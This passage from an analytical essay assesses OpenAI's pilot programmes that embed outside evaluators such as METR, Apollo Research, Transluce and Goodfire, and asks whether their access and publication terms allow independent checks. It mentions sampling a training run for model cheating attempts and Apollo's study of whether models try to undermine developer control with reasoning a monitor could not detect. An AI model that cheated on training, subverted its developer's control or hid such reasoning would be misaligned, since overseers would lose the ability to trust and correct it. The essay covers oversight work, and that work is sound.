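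0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The 3,000 attempts would not support that conclusion if OpenAI had chosen them. Even a rate just below one in a thousand would mean nearly 10,000 cheating attempts in a run of ten million, so METR will probably need targeted searches as well as random samples.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to do this, which also concerns the reward setup, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Answering the second question could show how much evaluators can rely on a chain of thought that contains no sign of subversion.

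Apollo will publish two reports, under terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish questions Apollo couldn't answer from those it never asked.

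Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards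 for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors investigate. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also consider the pilots a retreat from the pledge. On the evidence so far, the critics are right about "employee-like access", since few employees work without Slack or need permission to talk to a colleague.

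Outside researchers would need enough time as well as more access. Those who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team with four months can check more of its own work, but the records of a large training run are much longer than those of one incident.

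None of the tasks OpenAI announced for the four organisations includes confirming Astra's architecture or measuring how much of a benchmark was in the model's training data. Measuring that overlap would be a good task for an embedded evaluator, who could search the data for the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified and publish the percentage found. OpenAI wouldn't have to reveal any source, and the public would have to trust only the evaluator's search and OpenAI's word that the data were complete.
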